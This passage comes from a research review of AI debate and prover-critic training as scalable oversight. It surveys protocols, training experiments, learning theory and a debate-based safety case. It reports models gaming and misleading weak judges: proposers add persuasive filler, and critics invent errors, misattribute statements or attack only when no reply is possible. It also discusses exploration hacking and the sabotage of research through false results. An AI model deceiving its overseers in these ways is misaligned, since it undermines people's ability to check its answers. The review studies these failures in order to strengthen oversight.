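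The experiment confirms that the verifier's work stays small, but it isn't a realistic test of oversight. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the majority was already fairly robust. They point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a proposer by sampling about as many sets of pixels itself. The method becomes useful for calculations that do more with the answers than count them, but they haven't tested it on such a calculation.

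### Which arguments meet the conditions

| Protocol | Needs an able opponent? | What must the argument be like? | What else must hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | Yes | It splits into ever simpler subclaims until the judge can settle one | The debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Yes | The proposer can write it out in steps that a person could judge | The debaters can predict human judgements accurately |
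| Prover-estimator debate | Yes | Small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion | An honest proposer knows the answer to every subclaim |
| Single-prover proof | No | The conclusion survives a small share of wrong judgements | The cheapest version needs secure cryptography |
| Rewinding | No | The conclusion survives a small share of wrong judgements | The verifier can reset everything the proposer remembers |

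Doubly-efficient debate best fits mathematical proofs and programs, which an AI system can often write out in full. They usually fail if a single step fails, so they are neither stable nor robust. A review of many studies fits the assumptions of stability and robustness much better. Many arguments in ordinary language combine both kinds of reasoning. The case for approving a drug might rest on hundreds of studies and on the single premise that they measured the right outcome. A judge could check any number of studies at random without learning that this premise is false.

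The theorems also assume that the parties know exactly how the conclusion follows from the subclaims, but in ordinary reasoning the mistake is often in that step. The cylinder refuted Euler's formula even though it satisfied every stated lemma, because the proof relied on assumptions that nobody had mentioned. A critic allowed to attack only the listed subclaims would have found nothing wrong. In response to a similar problem, Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the subclaims support, so that the critic can dispute the inference itself. This makes the protocol fairer, but the judge then has to assess the kind of reasoning that splitting the argument was supposed to simplify.

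Human judges would also have to give the same answer to a question, or at least the same distribution of answers, regardless of what came before it. But people's answers depend on wording and context, and a subclaim may change meaning when the judge sees it without the rest of the argument. Questioning a saved copy of the proposer can settle what the proposer meant by the subclaim, but not how a person will read it.

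Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety case based on debate would still need. It is unclear how often AI debaters would produce such arguments. Irving thinks the oversight experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem, and he hopes for more debates with people and for datasets designed to expose it.

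## Training proposer and critic against each other

The theorems about debate assume optimal players. Developers have to train such players, and training strengthens whatever wins the judge's approval. Irving, Christiano and Amodei originally proposed debate as a training method, but many later experiments only prompted models to argue. Several groups have now trained proposers and critics, with conflicting results.

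### What the game rewards

Kenton and colleagues have the judge read the proposer's solution and the critic's response, then vote eight times on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. Neither reward is calculated using the correct answer. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

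Some simple algebra shows what each side can gain. Let a be the share of the proposer's answers that are right, s the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and e the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On average,

$$r = as+(1-a)e = e+a(s-e)$$

As long as s is greater than e, the proposer gains by being right more often. It can also gain by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises e. This is called judge hacking. A good critic counters it by exposing wrong answers, which lowers e.

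But the critic also gains by lowering s, which means persuading the judge to reject right answers. If 75% of the answers are right, cutting s by ten percentage points raises the critic's average reward by 7.5 points, while cutting e by ten raises it by only 2.5. If 95% are right, the gains are 9.5 and 0.5. So the better the proposer gets, the more the critic can gain from false objections. Training keeps the critic honest only if it is much harder to convince the judge with false objections than with true ones.

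### Two experiments from 2024

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training a model to convince a weak AI judge also makes its solutions easier for people to check. Human contractors had 45 seconds to assess each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. Rewarding a model only for right answers helped it solve more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately.

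In their alternative, one model plays two roles before a small judge, called the verifier, and there is no critic. As the helpful prover, the model gets the most reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it gets the most reward for wrong solutions that do. In each round, the researchers use the answer key to train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so that it learns to reject the sneaky prover's latest wrong solutions.

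Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and by the end people were as good at checking its solutions as they had been before it was trained. But it still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to reduce this gap by training one model to solve problems and another to translate the finished solutions into an easily checked form.

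The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover. With a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Better settings might have helped in both cases. The experiment is good evidence that solutions a small model can check are also easier for hurried people to check. However, most adults could solve these problems themselves with more time, and the method requires problems with known correct answers.

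In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters without using an answer key. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model defended assigned answers to questions about a story, and each was rewarded based on the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was more capable than the debaters but saw only the passages of the story that they quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not raise it.

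After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story, which probably helped the judge. Their attacks on each other seem to have mattered much less. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as after two-turn debates. The experiment therefore supports showing a judge the evidence for both sides, but only weakly supports having debaters criticize each other.

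### A critic keeps the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues tested criticism more directly, because their judge could see the whole problem and was weaker than the model being trained. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. A single model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role, and was trained in both.

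| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Judge after reading a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the lone judge and the answer key:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 0.45$$

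Two percentage points is a small gain, and it comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The critic also kept the judge reliable for much longer. That stability matters more, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

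In the transcripts, the proposer trained without a critic learned to add text meant to sway the verdict instead of justifying the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

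A finding by Kenton and colleagues helps explain why judge hacking spreads so easily. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, a model learning from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on, while a model learning from the judge alone showed a smaller gap in its reward. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits it uses everywhere.

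### What the critic learned

The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped. It also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Defining the terms before anyone objects, as the template requires, would leave less room for such quibbles.

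Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to argue against the solution. The reward could also override bad instructions. Proposers prompted to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had acquired bad aims through training might be harder to correct.

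To see whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic with the answer key. When they rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore tell right solutions from wrong ones better than it could convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

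The rules of the game may have added to the difficulty. The judge had to rule on the final answer, so even after a false step was found, someone still had to work out the right answer.

### An extra turn for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The proposer alone quickly fooled this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with a critic and no reply. In preliminary tests, the reply did not help the normal judge.

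This seems to be because the weak judge believed almost anything the critic said. When the critic had the last word, it often invented errors or attributed statements to the proposer that the proposer never made. The proposer's reply returned the judge's attention to the mathematics, though it became loud and accusatory. So the extra turn improved the verdicts without making either side argue more honestly. This result is the best evidence so far that a reply helps, since replies made little difference when untrained debaters argued over a fixed answer.

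### The price of a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

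They think debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. The word limit works, but a subtle error in a long solution may take more than 150 words to explain. The limit also makes only one way of misleading the judge less effective, and doesn't reward true objections more than false ones.

Other restraints failed. Asking the proposer to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made it decline faster, perhaps because the format left it less capacity for reasoning. The template also asks for numbered steps, so it may have the same problem, although no critic attacked the steps in that test. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up judge hacking.

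### Critics that win with false objections

A concurrent experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues describe as the closest to their own, turned out differently. Wells and others trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on easier contest problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, and with this judge it ended between the accuracy reached by training without a critic and that reached by training with an answer key. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

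The formula for r is consistent with the proposer improving while the judge got worse. Suppose that 75% of the proposer's answers are right, and that the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge is then correct 82.5% of the time. If false objections reduce these acceptance rates to 50% and 10%, the judge is correct only 60% of the time. But s − e falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, so the proposer still gains nearly as much from being right.

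A developer who wants only a better proposer might therefore accept a dishonest critic, but this would be a poor choice for oversight, where people also need to know whether a particular answer is right. It is also risky for training, because if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, s and e are both zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from. These results come from one training run per protocol, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

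### Whether the critic has to learn

Gould and others at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) separated the effect of having a critic from the effect of improving the critic. Training many versions would have been expensive, so they imitated training by selecting from many attempts. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker judge scored them all. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer or the critic always used the best of, say, ten attempts.

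On programming tasks, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, another case of judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a reply raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs in Lean. Improving the critic by selection made almost no difference on average. The main test had only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit.

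The average hides differences between questions. Choosing stronger criticisms helped on five of the ten programming questions, and Arcadia Alignment's researchers found that these criticisms were better at computing a counterexample, a case where the program fails. On another question, no criticism contained a working counterexample, and selecting for persuasive criticisms made the result worse.

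But their published example of a successful counterexample contains a mistake. In the task, a walker starts at the centre of N arms, each M points long, and steps to a random neighbouring point each time. The program must compute the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. The proposed formula is NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the sample answer of 20 for N = 2 and M = 2. The critic's counterexample is N = 2 and M = 1, where the formula gives 6 and the critic gives 4 as the right answer.

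In fact, the right answer is 5. The points now form a row of three, and the walker starts in the middle. The first step takes it to one end. Let E be the average number of further steps it needs to reach the other end. Two steps take it back to the middle and then to one of the two ends, with equal chances, so

$$E=2+\tfrac12E,\qquad E=4$$

The total is 1 + 4 = 5. The critic found a case that refutes the formula, but its own answer for that case was wrong too. After reading this criticism, the judge gave the program no chance of being right, compared with 59% after a weaker one. The judge's verdict was right, but it would have had the same reason to reject a correct program that printed 5.

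Gould and others also point out that ten attempts apply much less pressure than a long training run, so a fixed critic may fail later. There is some evidence for this. *RLAC* (2025) trained models to write programs and short biographies. A fixed critic's tests exposed real errors in 42% of cases at first but only 34% after three rounds, as the proposer learned to avoid them. With a critic that kept learning, the rate stayed above 39%. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than having no critic.

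### A failed attempt at prover-estimator training

Prover-estimator debate, in which the critic only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, was designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players on multiple-choice questions about long stories. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, supplied the ground truth for the final subclaims.

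They trained the estimator to minimise the squared error (y − p)², where p is the probability it gives that a subclaim is true, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 50% has an error of 0.25. The error fluctuated throughout training and never clearly improved. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and the model hardly changed. Runs with three- and eight-billion-parameter models also failed, and the larger model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

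The experiment mainly shows that small models can't yet play the game. It doesn't establish Guan and Hou's conclusions that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to this kind of training and that the problem isn't just the size of the models. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the story. The proposer couldn't divide a claim sensibly and training barely changed it, so its behavior isn't evidence of where the incentives would lead a competent proposer. Guan and Hou also never tested whether the method prevents obfuscated arguments.

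### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Models in training | Judge | Task | Who spoke last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Hard contest mathematics | The critic, within 150 words, or the proposer when it could reply |
| Wells and others | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B in the main runs | Easier contest mathematics | The critic |
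| Arcadia Alignment | None; selection from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-35B in the main test | Programs, puzzles and Lean proofs | The critic, or the proposer when it could reply |
| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Stronger models for the final subclaims | Questions about stories | The proposer chose which subclaim to pursue |

These experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate a cause. Kenton and colleagues emphasise task difficulty. Wells and others used a model that could already solve most of their problems, so they had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Easy problems produce few real errors, so a critic has to attack right answers to win. Kenton and colleagues' proposer was still wrong on a quarter of its problems at the end of training, which left the critic plenty of true objections to make.

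The judge's strength probably also matters. When Wells and others used the stronger Qwen3 model as judge, it too came to reject correct solutions, but more slowly and less often. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge believed invented errors that the normal judge resisted.

It is less clear whether a judge's skill or its distance from the model in training matters more. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school mathematics with eight judges and no critic. With a three-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Across the twelve combinations of model and judge, training fooled judges less deeply if they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at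 the start. Twelve combinations were too few to separate this from the effect of the distance between model and judge. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model in training, so the results provide little evidence about a judge that the model has overtaken.

Word limits are another likely cause, since Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated the game until they introduced a limit. Wells and others let their critic write several times as much. Having the last word can't explain the difference on its own, because the critic also had it in Kenton and colleagues' main runs. The last word seems to matter when the judge is too weak to check an objection and the proposer has no chance to correct it.

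### Rewarding only objections that pass a test

All of these critics earned their reward by persuading a judge. In the template, the critic instead proposes a counterexample to the claim, and the judge or a trusted program checks it. If the critic were rewarded only when the check confirms the counterexample, harsh language and invented errors would earn no reward, provided the check is sound.

*RLAC* comes closest to trying this. The proposer writes a biography or a program, and the critic names one thing likely to be wrong with it, such as a false date or an input that the program mishandles. A separate validator checks that one point, using Wikipedia for biographies and running the code for programs. If the point fails, the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0, and otherwise the proposer earns 1 and the critic 0. Let R(x, c) be 1 if output x passes check c, and 0 if not. An output is fully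 correct when

$$\min_c R(x,c)=1$$

so a critic that always finds a failing check, if there is one, makes it unnecessary to run the others.

Training the proposer and critic against each other worked well for biographies. After this training, 88.9% of the facts stated by an eight-billion-parameter model were correct, compared with 86.7% when every fact was checked during training. Training with the critic needed about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. For programs, the average score on a group of tests rose by 2.4 points for one model and 1.5 for another.

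The benefit depended on the validator. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones in the biography experiment, the smaller model ended up slightly less accurate than before training. In practice a check will be somewhere between perfect and random. Suppose it wrongly upholds an objection to a right answer with probability v, and the critic proves a wrong answer wrong with probability d. The critic's average reward is then

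$$av+(1-a)d$$

False objections supply half of this reward when v is a third of d if 75% of answers are right, and when v is a nineteenth of d if 95% are right. The check therefore has to become more reliable as the proposer improves. In the walker example, it would fail if it relied on the critic's own answer.

Testable objections also can't expose every fault. In the biography experiment, a proposer trained against a fixed critic got about 82% of its facts right, but partly by stating fewer facts. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a critic that kept learning. This resembles Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra, and is why the template records which cases a new version no longer covers. If a proof has a missing step, the critic may have nothing to run, so a strict rule would reward the proposer for gaps that no case can expose.

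*RLAC* did not use a weak judge that either side could mislead, because its validator had Wikipedia or could run the code. Zouak and colleagues trained a critic using a program that rewarded only working counterexamples. The critic became better at not disputing true theorems, but it had no proposer to compete with. A brief search in December 2026 found no experiment that trained both sides with a weak judge and rewarded the critic only for counterexamples that pass a test. Whether this would remove the reward for spurious criticism is therefore untested.

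## When refinement ends in truth and when only in a defensible claim

Giving a critic no reward for false objections would make an exchange more honest, but a claim could still be false after the critic runs out of objections. Computer scientists have proved that in some settings this can't happen, and their proofs show how much one has to assume to guarantee it.

### Learning from counterexamples

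In the 1980s the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied a learner that tries to identify an unknown rule by questioning a teacher who knows it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a case where it is wrong. In a membership query, the learner picks a case and the teacher says whether it fits the rule. An equivalence query is a round of conjecture and counterexample with a perfect critic.

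Suppose there are N possible rules, one of which is right, and the learner always proposes a rule that agrees with every answer so far. Each counterexample eliminates at least the proposed rule and never the right one, so the learner needs at most N − 1 counterexamples. That number can still be large. If the unknown rule is "only this 20-digit binary password is valid", each wrong guess eliminates only one of about a million possibilities.

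How much the learner can learn from a counterexample depends on the claim it refutes, so the learner does much better if it proposes the majority opinion, a rule that classifies each case the way most of the remaining rules do. A counterexample to the majority opinion rules out at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner that starts with a million possible rules will see at most 19 counterexamples. For the password, the majority opinion is that no password is valid, and the only counterexample is the password itself.

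Angluin's best-known algorithm works even with infinitely many possible rules. It learns finite-state machines, which read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. The algorithm uses both kinds of query to build a machine, adding at least one state after each counterexample. This machine never has more states than the smallest correct one, so if the smallest correct machine has n states, the algorithm needs fewer than n counterexamples.

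These results require a teacher who can confirm a correct rule, which a supervisor lacks. Angluin showed that random tests can replace the teacher if we accept a weaker guarantee. If a rule is wrong in at least 1% of cases, 300 random cases have about a 95% chance of exposing it. A rule that passes is probably wrong in less than 1% of cases like those tested. The function `largest` meets this standard on random lists of ten integers, since it fails on only one in 1,024, but the claim that it works on every list is false.

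### A synthesis loop that has to stop

Counterexample-guided program synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and others developed in the 2000s, uses the same idea to write programs. One component, the synthesizer, finds a program that gives the right result on every input in a record. A checker then searches for an input on which the program fails and adds it to the record. If S(p, x) means that program p meets its specification on input x, the loop is looking for a p such that

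$$\forall x\,S(p,x)$$

Suppose the synthesizer may change only the initial value of `best` in `largest`, and its options are 0, −1, −10, and the first number in the list.

| Starting value | Checker's counterexample | Function returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `[-3, -1]` | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | `[-3, -2]` | −1 | −2 |
| −10 | `[-20]` | −10 | −20 |
| First number in the list | None | | |

The loop must stop because there are finitely many candidates and each counterexample eliminates at least one. It stops at a correct program because the checker catches every incorrect candidate. If no candidate were correct, the loop would eliminate them all and report failure, which would also be a correct result. Choosing `[-20]` as the first counterexample would have made the loop faster, because it refutes the first three candidates at once.

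Now suppose the checker tries only numbers from −5 upwards. It still refutes 0 and −1 but finds nothing wrong with −10, so the loop stops there. The claim that this version works on every list is false, but it is defensible against that checker.

The loop can also fail with a perfect checker. Suppose the candidate starting values are the constants 0, −1, −2 and so on, without the option of starting at the first number in the list. Each constant fails on a list that contains only the next number down, and moving to the next constant repairs that failure. No constant is right for every list, so the process never ends, even though each version passes all the old counterexamples and is right on more lists than the one before.

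Having infinitely many candidates is not a problem if the synthesizer eventually reaches the right one. If it tries candidates in a fixed order, always taking the first that fits the record, and the right one is in position N, the loop needs at most N − 1 counterexamples. A proposer that always keeps some constant in its candidate, whatever the constant's value, would never reach the right one.

### When consistency is the only test

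Often no checker can cover every case, and critics can only look for contradictions. In the 1970s the Italian logician Roberto Magari modelled this kind of trial and error with what he called dialectical systems. *Trial and Error Mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) develops his idea and cites Lakatos's arguments against equating mathematical theories with fixed sets of axioms.

A dialectical system has a list of statements and some rules of deduction. It works as follows:

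1. It provisionally accepts the next statement on the list.
2. It keeps deriving consequences from the statements it has accepted.
3. If it derives a contradiction, it finds the earliest point in the list by which the accepted statements already produce one. It drops the statement at that point, sets aside everything after it, and carries on from the next statement.

The system's final theses are the statements that it accepts at some stage and never drops afterward. If the rules alone don't produce a contradiction, the system can drop the first statement at most once, the second at most twice, the third at most four times, and so on. Each statement's status therefore settles eventually. But an observer generally can't tell when it has settled, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to appear.

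Amidei and colleagues also study systems that replace a faulty statement instead of dropping it. In one version, a contradiction triggers the replacement. In another, a lesser problem, which they call the counterexample, can trigger it. Unlike dropping, replacement can go on forever. If every replacement fails, the system never settles that position or any after it, and its final theses are only what follows from the earlier statements. The endless series of constants for `largest` would have this effect.

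Amidei and colleagues show that if the rules include classical logic and don't lead to a contradiction by themselves, the final theses form a complete theory, which contains every sentence or its negation. But if a dialectical system starts from the standard axioms for whole numbers, its final theses can't be exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly those true sentences, but some formula does pick out the final theses, because a computer can work them out in the limit, changing its answer about each sentence only finitely often. Since the final theses are complete, they must therefore include at least one false sentence.

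One such sentence could be "these axioms lead to a contradiction". Mathematicians believe it is false, and Kurt Gödel proved that if it is false, the axioms can't refute it. The system therefore permanently accepts whichever comes first on the list, the sentence or its negation. If the sentence is false, a critic who looked only for inconsistencies would never defeat it, but asking to see the contradiction would at least show the judge that the proposer couldn't produce one.

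Amidei and colleagues are mainly interested in the mathematics of these limits, not in whether the systems describe real research. But their argument shows that unlimited time and flawless logic don't guarantee truth if consistency is the only test.

### Positions that answer every objection

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed abstract argumentation, a model that represents which arguments attack which others but not whether any of them are true. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack one another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that outside argument.

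The dispute between Alpha and Rho over the small stellated dodecahedron gives a simple example:

- A: The faces of the star are pentagrams.
- B: The faces of the star are triangles.
- C: The star refutes Euler's formula.

A and B attack each other. B also attacks C, because with triangular faces the total is 2 and the formula holds.

$$A \leftrightarrow B \rightarrow C$$

B attacks both members of {A, C}, but A attacks B in return, so the set is admissible. The set {B} is also admissible, because B attacks its only attacker, A. Both sets counter every attack, but one implies that the star refutes Euler's formula and the other implies that it doesn't. A judge who accepted any admissible set would therefore accept whichever one the proposer held.

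Dung also defined a more cautious standard. The judge first accepts the arguments that no other argument attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and repeats the second step until it adds nothing. In the example every argument has an attacker, so the cautious judge accepts nothing. If the class had agreed beforehand that faces may cross one another, that agreement would attack B and would itself be unattacked. The judge could then accept A and C.

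The model, like the software that tracks Lakatos's game, contains only the arguments that somebody has made, so even a cautious judge can accept a false claim that nobody has thought to attack.

### How much survival should count for

A simple calculation shows how much confidence repeated criticism can justify. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose half of a proposer's claims are true, and true claims always survive. Of the false claims, the critic can never refute a share h to the judge's satisfaction. It catches each of the others with probability d in every round. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is true after surviving k rounds is

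$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\left[h+(1-h)(1-d)^k\right]}=\frac{1}{1+h+(1-h)(1-d)^k}$$

With d = 0.6, this gives the following probabilities.

| Share h of false claims the critic can never refute | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4% | 94.0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 65.8% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.6 | 56.8% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

The term with d disappears as the rounds go on, but h stays, so surviving them can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1/h, which is 5 when h is 0.2. A claim that started with a 10% chance of being true could therefore never get above about 36%.

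Gemini 3 Pro failed to expose the faults in seven of 100 faulty contest programs, even with a hundred attempts at each. That would put a realistic h at roughly 0.07 and the ceiling at about 93%. But the programmers weren't trying to hide the faults from a critic, whereas a proposer in training has an incentive to produce claims that nobody can refute.

If training raised h from 0.2 to 0.6, the ceiling would fall from 83.3% to 62.5%, and the share of claims that survive many rounds would rise from 60% to 80%. A developer without the ground truth might mistake that rise for progress. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes this kind of failure when a model trains against its own verdicts without a reference answer. A critic can slow the decline but may not stop it. When Kenton and colleagues gave their weakened judge an extra reply from the proposer, it started out less reliable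 than the normal judge with a critic alone, and its reliability fell about as fast.

The calculation optimistically assumes that true claims always survive. Suppose each round wrongly eliminates 5% of the remaining true claims but none of the false claims that the critic can't refute. With h at 0.2, the probability that a surviving claim is true peaks at about 79% after four or five rounds, and further criticism lowers it to 64% after twenty. If wrong objections eliminated true claims and these false claims equally often, the ceiling would not change. So a developer needs to know whether wrong objections work better against plain true claims than against polished false ones.

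### The case that honesty wins

A fixed h is a pessimistic assumption if training can reward critics for exposing dishonesty and proposers for avoiding it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, introduced a mathematical framework for studying when debate has this effect. Buhl and colleagues work out what a developer would have to show in practice. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four claims:

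1. Debate training has come close to a global equilibrium, in which both players use their best strategies most of the time.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Training continues while the system is in use and keeps that share low.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

The first claim fails if a model holds back during training. A critic might avoid some good counterarguments to keep people from learning of them, and training can't reinforce a move that the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. In the calculation above, exploration hacking would keep h high even though the critic could refute the claims. They suggest testing for this by freezing the proposer and training the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was already playing its best. They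 have other ideas of this kind but say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

The second claim depends on the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to deal with obfuscated arguments. It also requires people to answer the final questions reliably enough that honest answers earn more reward than dishonest ones.

The last two claims depend on low stakes. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and m the delay before the system is retrained. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most of the order of

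$$\rho\, m\sqrt{T}$$

If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks. But the bound doesn't help when a single decision could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

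Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument of this kind yet. Even if someone could, the argument would establish a limit on how often the system is wrong without identifying which answers are wrong. That may be enough for routine research, where later work can correct an occasional mistake, but it is much less useful to a supervisor deciding whether one important claim is true.

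### Errors that debaters can look for

Human judges don't make mistakes at random. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased and context-dependent judgement among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. Debate adds a difficulty, because the debaters influence which question reaches the judge. If a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, a dishonest proposer needs only one line of argument that ends at a question in that 1%. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer towards such blind spots.

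*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a possible defence. The critic may replace the judge's answers with any others, but only on a share ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that would survive any such set of errors. To stop the critic from changing its choices later, the protocol saves a copy of it at the start and queries the copy to find which answers to replace. Sampling questions at random then shows whether it replaces too many.

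Choosing which questions to sample is difficult. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may end up asking them very strange questions, all of which could fall within the 1% they get wrong.

The defence may also prevent true claims from winning. A commenter on the post gives the example of debating whether a particular program ever stops running. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so the critic could overrule every answer that matters. The proposer would then win only if it could prove its claim without the judge's help. The post doesn't settle how large ε should be. One suggestion in the discussion is to estimate it by having larger or more expert teams answer the same questions. Another is to raise it until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, though the person suggesting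 this admits it "isn't amazing".

Voudouris proposes using a jury, which helps if the jurors make different mistakes and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If seven jurors vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. But if the debaters find a question on which each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority's chance is about 29%, which is worse than a single juror's.

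AI jurors tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports error correlations of 0.94–0.97 among repeated votes by Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for stronger MiniMax judges. By the usual formula for correlated votes, n jurors with correlation c are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent ones. Seven jurors with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3, and with 0.95 hardly more than one. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). The errors can also lean in one direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the mistakes by the three best small judges were wrong acceptances.

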